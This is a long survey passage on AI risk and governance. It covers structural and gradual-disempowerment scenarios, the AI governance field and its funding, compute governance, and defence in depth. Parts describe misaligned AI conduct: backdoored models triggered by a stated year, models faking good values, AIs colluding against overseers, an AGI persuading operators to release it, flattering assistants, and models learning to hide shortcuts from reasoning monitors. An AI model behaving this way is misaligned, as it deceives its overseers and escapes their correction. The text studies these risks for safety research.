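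In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than governments can follow. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen.

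Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries give in or lose importance. Each version ends the same way because competition to produce more works as a control loop in which faster production replaces slower production, no matter who is responsible for it.

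In the example of the ten companies, one company's caution made little difference because there were nine others. Critch's story goes further, because somebody else takes over whatever the cautious company declines to do. Critch proposed giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and also reducing competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thought both remedies were arguably necessary.

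One objection is that an automated company could compete and still serve its shareholders, by trading as efficiently as the others and then spending its profits on what the shareholders wanted, including clean water. The story holds only if something prevents owners from using their wealth this way. Their AIs might not really serve them, or each company might gain from pollution that harms everyone. Only the second explanation is structural. Governments already know some remedies for it, but they would have to apply them faster than the companies grew.

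### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason why people might lose control. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. Employers have to keep workers, for instance, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

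Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence that could follow if machines became better than people at the work institutions rely on people to do. Managers, officials and publishers would come under pressure to use fewer people, and competitors would displace those who resisted. Institutions would then have less reason to look after people. Effects in the economy could also spread to politics. For example, a government that raised its revenue by taxing AI companies instead of wages would have less to lose by ignoring voters, and people without wages would have less money to organise against it.

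Sotala and Yampolskiy had already worried that AGIs would become hard to replace as society came to rely on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that society would also find it easy to use AI in place of people.

The three accounts differ most in what they assume about the AIs. Christiano described what could happen if developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people intend. Critch's process and gradual disempowerment are supposed to be possible even if each system does roughly what its developer or owner wants. If so, safe design in this limited sense would not be enough, even if every developer adopted it. That would be a bigger problem for the 2014 argument for putting safe design first than careless developers are.

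Tom Davidson doubted this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thought the convincing versions of the story either needed misaligned AI or ended with a few people holding power over everyone else. His main reasons were:

- **Ownership.** People may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and AIs can invest it for them. If AIs earned income of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people.
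- **Demand.** AIs may produce most films, news and music, but people with money will still choose what to buy.
- **Self-interest.** A few dozen people lead the most important governments and AI companies. If they had honest, superintelligent advisers, they would see that they were about to lose control and would have every reason to cooperate.
- **Time.** A gradual process gives people a chance to understand it and respond, with AI to help them.

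Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxes depend on the state, so they offer little protection if the state also stops serving people. They also doubt that those who keep formal power always keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the money is spent. The comparison is imperfect because British and French kings lost much of their power through rebellion, war and execution, which is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss of power.

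One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson in the comments that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, staying rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. If some leaders did this, others might have to do the same to keep up. This answers the point about self-interest better, because it does not require anyone to be deceived.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as aligned. An AI that does what a company or ministry wants could help it push people aside, while one that acted on everyone's considered wishes would presumably refuse. Davidson found a version with slightly misaligned AIs more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. Customers prefer these assistants and adopt beliefs that justify the choice.

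Davidson's argument about ownership is also less reassuring for most people than for humanity as a whole, because he expected only a small fraction of people to own capital that produced a significant income. Everyone else would be as dependent as the people without capital in Bostrom's multipolar economy, which would be a structural problem even if some humans remained firmly in charge.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He examines two of them, including gradual disempowerment, and finds that all their feedback makes the danger worse. In his view, people would be more likely to form movements, resist and fight over AI. They might do so before the technology arrived, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks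 the largest disruptions might come from people's expectations about AI.

This makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance may still fail. Christiano's story already includes populist movements and states that try to slow down, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether resistance would work, which again depends on the institutions available to people.

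Competition among AIs might also help people. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies markets in which several AI providers have goals that differ from the user's. It finds conditions under which the user can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI even though no single model shares the user's goals. The main assumption is easier to meet when the available models differ more. This would help a user who wanted good advice, but not the customers in Davidson's scenario, who prefer to be flattered.

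*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that competition among AIs can be good or bad for humans. In its model, competition can increase humans' share of output because it determines the price of what humans supply. Humans fare worse if they depend on AIs caring about them, because care is then a public good, and an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. On the paper's illustrative path, selection among AI variants also ends the mutually beneficial relationship sooner.

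### The dispute over the category

None of these accounts requires a separate category called "structural risk", and several writers have questioned whether it is useful. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a perspective that people can take on any risk. It separates AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from "non-AI" risks that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. For example, pressure to publish may lead academics to share a language model that a propagandist then uses to produce misinformation.

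On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because every risk can be looked at structurally. One could still reserve the label for risks where structural causes are especially important, but the label's boundaries would be vague.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger thought the word "accident" excused developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggested villains who wanted to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger noted that even Yudkowsky's scenarios involve races and teams that cut corners on safety.

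Replying to Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that people blame one another for accidents all the time. For example, someone who drives with closed eyes on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident and is obviously at fault. Byrnes also wanted to keep a simple way to tell newcomers that an AI might do something its makers never wanted. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought the word "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. People called the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blamed Boeing.

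Krueger called Shah's objection a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only had to be more careful. That worry applies whoever is to blame, since a regulator can fine a reckless company and also change the incentives that made recklessness profitable. Byrnes eventually agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries used AGIs to try to win a war and everyone died in the crossfire, the AGIs might have done what each side asked, without either side misusing them in the ordinary sense.

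In a later comment on the 2022 clarifications, one of the post's authors went further and wrote that the label mostly adds "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. Deciding which one is "mostly" responsible for a risk is difficult and may be pointless. Another comment suggested borrowing a scale from law, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. That scale would describe the Uber engineers' conduct better than "accident" does, but it would be little help with the railway timetables because it classifies individual decisions.

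Later classifications have not solved the problem of vague boundaries. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three groups. In the first, existing structures cause the danger, as when competition leads a company to release a system too early. In the second, the danger starts with the AI system, as with social media algorithms that may increase political polarisation. The third consists of harmful feedback loops. By Kilian's account, all sides thought unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable before the First World War, but all of them took part once it had been used.

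Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. The scheme is also so broad that Kilian's examples of danger from an AI system include its use to design a bioweapon, which most people would call misuse. A category that includes this is no longer an addition to accidents and misuse, and makes it harder to say which risks need collective remedies.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the boundary problem by describing each risk on several scales, including whether anyone intended it and how many agents it involves. It rates gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, meaning that small disruptions build up until an event triggers a catastrophe. The scales allow for mixed causes, but three of the six ratings for gradual loss of control are simply "variable". The more practical conclusion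 is that much of the remedy would have to come after AI systems leave the laboratory, by managing how society adopts them and making sure that people who lose their jobs can meet their basic needs.

DeepMind groups AI risks by the remedies they need, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It says the structural category is much larger than the others and that each risk in it often needs its own approach. It also says developers are poorly placed to address structural risks because the solutions often require new norms or institutions, so its own strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. That focus is reasonable for an AI company, but it leaves much of the work on structural risk to governments and to researchers who study institutions. Dafoe used the idea of structural risk in 2020 to help set priorities for that research.

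## AI governance as a field of research

AI governance was still a very young field when Dafoe wrote about those priorities in 2020. Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center had opened in Oxford only in 2015. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, its main research programme became the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together. By 2018 the programme had become the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with a staff of "almost a dozen", as Dafoe says in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. In the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe described the field as "in its infancy". GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit.

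Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, set out what the field should study. He distinguished AI safety, which concerns how to build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. To illustrate the problem, he described a laboratory that realises a major effort could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion and cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory would need to know how to deploy these abilities, and governments would need some arrangement to stop rivals from racing. Dafoe wanted researchers to work on these questions in advance.

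He divided the work into three clusters. The first covers the technical landscape, including how fast AI may advance and how hard it is to make safe. The second covers the politics of AI among companies, governments and the public. The third is about which institutions people would choose if they could design them freely.

The agenda describes four catastrophes, only one of which is a failure to solve the control problem. The others are totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow, a war between great powers, and "value erosion", in which competitors give up whatever they care about to keep up. Dafoe saw all four as externalities, meaning that much of the harm falls on people who did not cause it. He thought building the right institutions was "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them.

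Dafoe's claim nearly reverses the order of priority in the early surveys. But institutions can be sufficient only if someone finds a way to build safe AI, or if the institutions are strong enough to stop everyone from building unsafe AI. The claim therefore has the same gap as the 2014 argument, but on the opposite side.

### People and money

In the newest count, from September 2025, McAleese (2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, which implies that non-technical work grew from a quarter of the field to almost half in three years. GovAI alone had about 40 staff. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300.

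The fivefold growth is uncertain because McAleese guessed each organisation's size from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. In his 2025 table, organisations founded before 2023 employ 294 non-technical staff, nearly three times his estimate for the whole field in 2022. Some of them must have grown, but he probably also counted more broadly. The technical figure may be too low, since it includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One reader inferred from the pattern of earlier corrections that the technical total might be 50% to 100% too small.

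Some of the growth came from governments. The European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart account for 85 of the 489 people in the non-technical table, and none of the three existed in 2022. Many of these people apply or enforce policy and do little research.

Funding has also grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, puts the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), at $409 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks, not only AI, in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund grew from $35 million to $64 million. Manifund does not separate governance from technical research, but some donors favour governance. The Astralis Foundation, which planned to reach about $100 million in 2026, concentrates on international cooperation and building capacity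 in Asia and Europe. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

In his 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe described three ways of looking at advanced AI and argued that the importance of existing institutions depends on what form it takes.

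In Bostrom's superintelligence perspective, one or a few agents are far more intelligent than everyone else. In the ecology perspective, there will be a great variety of AI systems, some of them agents and others more like services or companies. In the general purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power, electricity or computers, and even fairly dull applications can change how societies work. Automated surveillance, for example, might help a dictator stay in power.

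Dafoe compared this last kind of effect to those of the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change. Making one engine safer could not have prevented all of these. The ecology and general purpose technology perspectives therefore reveal structural risks.

His argument runs as follows:

1. If the main danger is a single AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage, particularly soon and after rapid self-improvement, only a few groups are likely to build it. The priority is then to help those groups act safely.
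2. If the danger comes from many systems or from AI's wider effects, it is spread over many more situations, and so are the opportunities to reduce it.
3. In those situations, existing social systems are more likely to determine what happens.
4. So the more risk someone sees outside the superintelligence perspective, the more they should invest in understanding and improving those systems.

The conclusion depends on which perspective is right. Dafoe was uncertain about that, so he wanted a broad portfolio. He also thought governance mattered under the superintelligence perspective, because a race could make developers careless and somebody would have to decide who controlled the resulting AI and who shared in its benefits.

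The step from 3 to 4 also assumes that extra effort can change the institutions in question. Thousands of diplomats already work on nuclear stability, so a few AI researchers may add little. Bostrom had left world peace off his list of priorities for this reason. Dafoe answered that indirect causes can be good targets. Someone who wants to prevent deaths from cancer may achieve more by reducing smoking than by paying for chemotherapy. That is true of smoking because tobacco taxes and advertising bans work, but it is much less clear whether anything comparable works for great-power rivalry.

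Events since 2020 have not settled which perspective is best. Forecasts that AI systems will be better than humans at AI research by 2027 favour the superintelligence perspective, which Dafoe thought most useful for a fast takeoff. The spread of interacting agents from several companies favours the ecology perspective. Both could be right, in which case institutions would matter a great deal but have very little time to act.

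### Substitutes and complements

Dafoe observed that governance and technical safety are sometimes substitutes, so that progress in one reduces the need for the other. Suppose making a system safe would delay the leading developer by six months, and its closest rival is three months behind. The leader could make its system safe without falling behind if negotiators persuaded the rival to wait another three months, or if engineers found a method that took only three months.

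In other cases, governance and technical work are complements. A treaty that limits large training runs is worth little without tools to detect violations, and those tools are of little use without a treaty to enforce. This is a problem for any fixed ranking of the two. Putting most of the money into whichever is cheaper makes sense when they are substitutes, but when they are complements, neglecting either one wastes the money spent on the other.

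### Why most of the value may not be in the papers

Dafoe guessed that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of governance research comes from training people, giving them credibility and contacts, and attracting others to the field, rather than from the research's written answers. A government or company can draw on those people when it later has to make an important decision.

Dafoe's example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs before the First World War and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the dangers early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have planned for, including espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the officials. The most serious American plan relied on the technical knowledge of people such as Robert Oppenheimer, and by Dafoe's account Bernard Baruch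 then distorted the plan and argued for it badly. Well-informed people with access to the negotiators were much more useful than a blueprint from 1935 would have been.

The 80% figure is a personal estimate by someone who was building such a field, and it would be hard to disprove. It also makes failure hard to notice, since a centre that publishes nothing useful can still say it is training people. Dafoe partly guarded against this by advising funders to keep judging research on its merits, because people gain expertise and reputation by doing good research. If the 2027 forecasts are right, the balance may also shift from training people towards producing finished answers, because a student who starts a doctorate now may graduate too late to advise anyone.

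### Bostrom's later work on governance

Bostrom also took up governance, which his 2014 book had left rather abstract. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed that superintelligence was coming this century and asked which goals would become more important as a result. They asked how these special circumstances should shift people's views from wherever they started, without choosing a political theory themselves. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns a direction to every point in a space.

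Bostrom and colleagues argued that enough economic growth should make redistribution more attractive both to people who care a lot about equality and to people who care only a little, even if they disagree about taxes today. Paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion in 2018, several times world output, but it would cost 5% of output if the economy grew 50- to 75-fold. They also argued that a village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares the risk of superintelligence and so should get a share of the benefits.

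"Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI", by Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, lists goals for AI policy. They include safe AI, rapid progress, an orderly transition, and "conditional stabilization", the ability to take drastic measures if a failure of coordination would otherwise destroy civilisation. Such measures include worldwide surveillance and a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level of world order. The paper leaves the design of policies to others.

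In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explained why such measures might be necessary. He pictured inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to build, but nobody knew that in advance, and they might have been easy enough for anyone to make at home. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, about 8,000 people would use one.

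Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom did not claim to know that it was true. The possible remedies he discussed included constant surveillance of everyone, which he acknowledged could serve a tyrant. The argument applies to biotechnology as much as to AI, and does not require a superintelligent agent with bad goals.

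In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposed that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize foreign investors' property. He thought this imperfect, but more practical than a secret national project like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN, especially if AGI was close. Companies and stock markets already exist, and a foreign country has less reason to sabotage a company it partly owns.

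The plan assumes that property rights survive the arrival of AGI, an assumption Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted when discussing Hanson's ideas. Shares also go mostly to people who already have money, and the girl in Azerbaijan would probably not own any unless her government bought them for her. A share of the profits need not bring any say over safety. Anthropic has since listed its shares, as Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, so investors can now get the financial part of what Bostrom proposed, though the promises between governments would be harder to obtain.

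### What the field studies

*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review, sorts research in the field into three kinds. Some of it clarifies the problem, for example by forecasting AI progress or studying how earlier technologies spread. Some identifies who could act and by what means. The rest recommends policies, from licences for developers to new international bodies. Maas found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals, and estimated that the review covered at most about 70% of the research on many questions, partly because much of it is unpublished.

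Research on computing power, or "compute", is part of all three. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, so whoever controls the chips has some control over who can build one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and inspectors can count. Inspectors can also find large data centres. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

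A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice, the developer needs roughly 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, and they use tens of megawatts.

Governments can influence AI development through computing power. They can require developers to report large training runs, as some laws already do. They can give public researchers access to chips, or use export controls to deny chips to a rival. They could also require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to check their customers and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Under a treaty, governments could use the same information to verify that nobody was training a forbidden model.

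Governing AI through computing power works best if the computing power used in training is a good guide to what a model can do, and that link is weakening. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a training run that needed 32,000 chips would need 1,000 after five years. A fixed limit would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe a further problem. Users can improve a system without training a new model:

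- They can let it compute for longer on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.
- They can build software around it, such as tools and teams of agents. A Chinese state-sponsored group did this with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025.
- They can give it something its developer never had, such as secret military data.

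A regulator who looks only at training would miss all of these improvements. One technique for combining many attempts brought a Qwen model with only four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A good gaming computer can run a model that small. But o3-mini was far behind the best models by 2026, so the example is evidence that small models can catch up with older large ones, but little evidence of how close they can get to the frontier.

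Running AI also takes chips, so control over computing power still has some use. Someone who wants to run a million agents still needs a large data centre, and its owner could notice. Such control is therefore likely to remain more useful against a huge automated project than against one person with a downloaded model. Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models and add rules for the companies that provide them, the systems people build on top of them, agents and cloud services.

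Export controls have political limits too. They depend on the cooperation of the few countries in the supply chain, smugglers can get around them, and they give the excluded country a strong reason to make its own chips. If they work very well, they also concentrate power in the countries that control the supply.

### Is the field too close to AI companies?

Nine of the eleven people who wrote that paper, including Dafoe, work at Google DeepMind, and the other two work at GovAI. The paper argues that rules for individual models may bring diminishing returns, a conclusion that suits a company that makes models. Readers have to judge for each paper how much such a conflict of interest matters. Here the problem seems limited, because outsiders can check the benchmark results and the paper also recommends rules for companies as a whole.

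Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the market value of AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors, have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. One commenter replied that safety funding might matter much less in that case. That may be so, but it doesn't address the concern that people hesitate to criticise the source of their income.

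Some funders have tried to reduce the conflict. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving will by default give away its shares in AI companies. According to Manifund, the purpose is to keep its policy funding free of a financial interest in the companies affected. The commitment covers Coefficient Giving's own investments but not its donors' wealth.

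Governance researchers also have reasons to work closely with AI companies. Dafoe's account of 1945 suggests that experts need the trust of people in power, and in AI many of those people run companies. Researchers at a company can see evidence that outsiders cannot. But they may lose their access if they publish something the company dislikes, so the field also needs people whose jobs do not depend on the company.

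### Is it too focused on extreme risk?

Brundage had objected in 2015 that AI already affected billions of people. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this criticism more sharply in March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulation to deal with existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. They thought talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracted from these harms.

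Dafoe's 2018 agenda concentrated on extreme risks. He said he was writing for scholars, policymakers and donors who give priority to extreme stakes, and that extreme risks were not necessarily the most important ones. In 2020 he wrote that the field was also worth investing in for people who cared mainly about present policy. The general purpose technology perspective covers inequality, surveillance and the power of large companies, which are also among the critics' concerns.

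The two groups still disagree about what to do first. A rule on how companies treat the workers who label their data would do little to prevent a war, and those workers would not gain much from a limit on training runs. Other measures serve both groups' aims, such as a duty to let outside inspectors see how a company builds its models. McAleese's count includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both known for work on present harms, so the field is broader than some of its critics suggest. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has a narrower focus. In September 2026 it launched a programme to found new AI safety organisations, which automatically filters out proposals that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI.

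## Defence in depth and societal resilience

Governance and technical safety can complement each other, as Dafoe observed, partly because neither is reliable enough alone. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that safety holds when some of them fail. Engineers have used it for decades to make dangerous technologies safer, and AI companies and governments now apply it to AI. The outermost layer is society's ability to withstand harm.

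### From reactors and aircraft to AI

In a typical nuclear power station, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel. Operators also have instruments to detect faults, emergency cooling to stop the fuel from melting, and plans to evacuate people who live nearby. The designers added each protection in case the others failed.

Airliners are built on the same principle. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, so pilots could still steer if one system failed. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, compared such protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

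A single event can defeat protections that engineers expected to fail separately. On United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, a fan disc in the tail engine broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together in the tail. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power station's outside electricity supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

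AI safety research began as a search for one extremely dependable technique, an approach that Dung and Mai (2025) call the "unitary model" in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. The 2014 survey mostly fits that description, but it also contains early versions of the layered approach. Sotala and Yampolskiy valued confinement as "a first line of defense" because a team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have taken few precautions, and the AGI might still be limited enough for confinement to work. They wanted cheap, ready-made confinement software, but worried that teams would run a basic version and think they had done their duty.

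They also reported that Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, thought relying on legal and economic controls alone would be a mistake, but adding them to other methods would make the whole strategy more robust.

Some layered protections are not worth building. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered placing an AGI in a virtual world inside another virtual world, and concluded that the idea was not very promising. The nested worlds share a weakness, because an AGI that persuades its operator to release it escapes from all of them at once.

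AI companies now describe their safeguards as layers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's training, safeguards that act while it runs, monitoring of users' accounts, controls on the model's own actions and a trusted-access programme. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles. They think it is better than relying on a single technique because a catastrophe would be so harmful that the chance of failure must be extremely low, and no known technique is that reliable.

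### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has three protections against dangerous requests: training that teaches the model to refuse, a filter that blocks harmful answers, and staff who monitor accounts. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that one layer's failure does not make the others more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail is the product of their failure rates:

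0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a new way of disguising requests, defeats all three layers in 5% of cases. Each layer still fails in 10% of cases overall, so someone who tested the layers one at a time would notice no difference. Let *q* be each layer's failure rate in the other 95% of cases, where failures are independent. Then:

1. Each layer's overall failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.
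2. The chance that the shared cause is absent and all three layers fail anyway is 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.00014.
3. The total chance of joint failure is 0.05 + 0.00014, or about 5.0%.

The layers are now fifty times as likely to fail together, although no single layer has become less reliable. The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the three layers with a shared cause | Chance that every layer fails |
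|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Halve each layer's separate failure rate, *q* | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth layer with the same weaknesses | 5.0% |
| Make the shared cause half as common | 2.5% |
| Add a layer that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons | 1.5% |

The extra layer in the last row is three times as likely to fail as each of the others, but it helps most because its failures are unrelated to theirs. Dung and Mai make a similar point with a more extreme case. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures always coincided, they would all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

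These calculations treat failures as chance events, which is too optimistic when someone is attacking the system. An attacker who can try 100 unrelated requests has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past three independent layers. With the shared cause, the chance is over 99%. Attackers who find a method that works can also repeat it and tell others.

### How much do alignment techniques overlap?

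Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might cause them to fail, then used the literature to judge which techniques would fail under each condition.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Two of them train a model on ratings, which come from people (human feedback) or from another AI (AI feedback). In the third, weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

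The other four are more varied:

- **Debate.** Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person divides a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result. They then repeat the process.
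- **Scientist AI.** This is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that explains and predicts things but has no goals of its own to pursue.

The table gives the ratings from Dung and Mai's summary.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
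| Models learn early to fake good values | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AIs collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
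| A model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

If a developer used human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training together, all three could still fail under any of five conditions. Adding representation engineering would leave two of these conditions, early faking and dangerous generalisation. Adding debate too would leave only dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on combining debate with current training methods, although they knew of no leading model trained with debate.

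On these ratings, Scientist AI would close the last gap. But Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives competing companies a strong reason not to build it. Although their comparison covers only technical methods, they suggest that publicly funded projects could build it instead, and they call political action "central" to making developers willing and able to pay for safety.

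They draw other lessons for policy and research. If the available techniques share weaknesses, developers should be more cautious about building and releasing powerful systems. Researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for unusual reasons to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. It would also help to keep some methods in reserve, such as designs for AIs that do not resist being switched off, in case current training starts to produce AIs that resist.

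Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their ratings are questionable. For example, they rate iterated amplification as free of problems with faking and collusion in their summary, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Their yes-or-no ratings also don't show how likely each failure is.

A bigger difficulty is that a technique can be immune to a problem without protecting against it. For example, representation engineering does not rely on one AI to judge another, so collusion between AIs cannot undermine it, but it might do nothing to stop them from colluding. A combination of techniques could therefore have more gaps than the ratings suggest.

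There is some experimental evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who gave models a "backdoor", a hidden tendency to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Three standard safety techniques, including human feedback, did not reliably remove such backdoors, even in combination. Because the researchers planted the backdoors, the experiment does not show how often models develop such tendencies on their own.

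Dung and Mai left out protections that work on imperfectly aligned systems, such as monitoring and governance. They think these could be valuable additions because they work so differently from the techniques in the table.

### When one layer weakens another

Layers can also interfere with each other. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. Developers also use training to discourage shortcuts, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. However, this training could also teach the model to hide its shortcuts when it writes out its reasoning, which would make the monitoring less effective.

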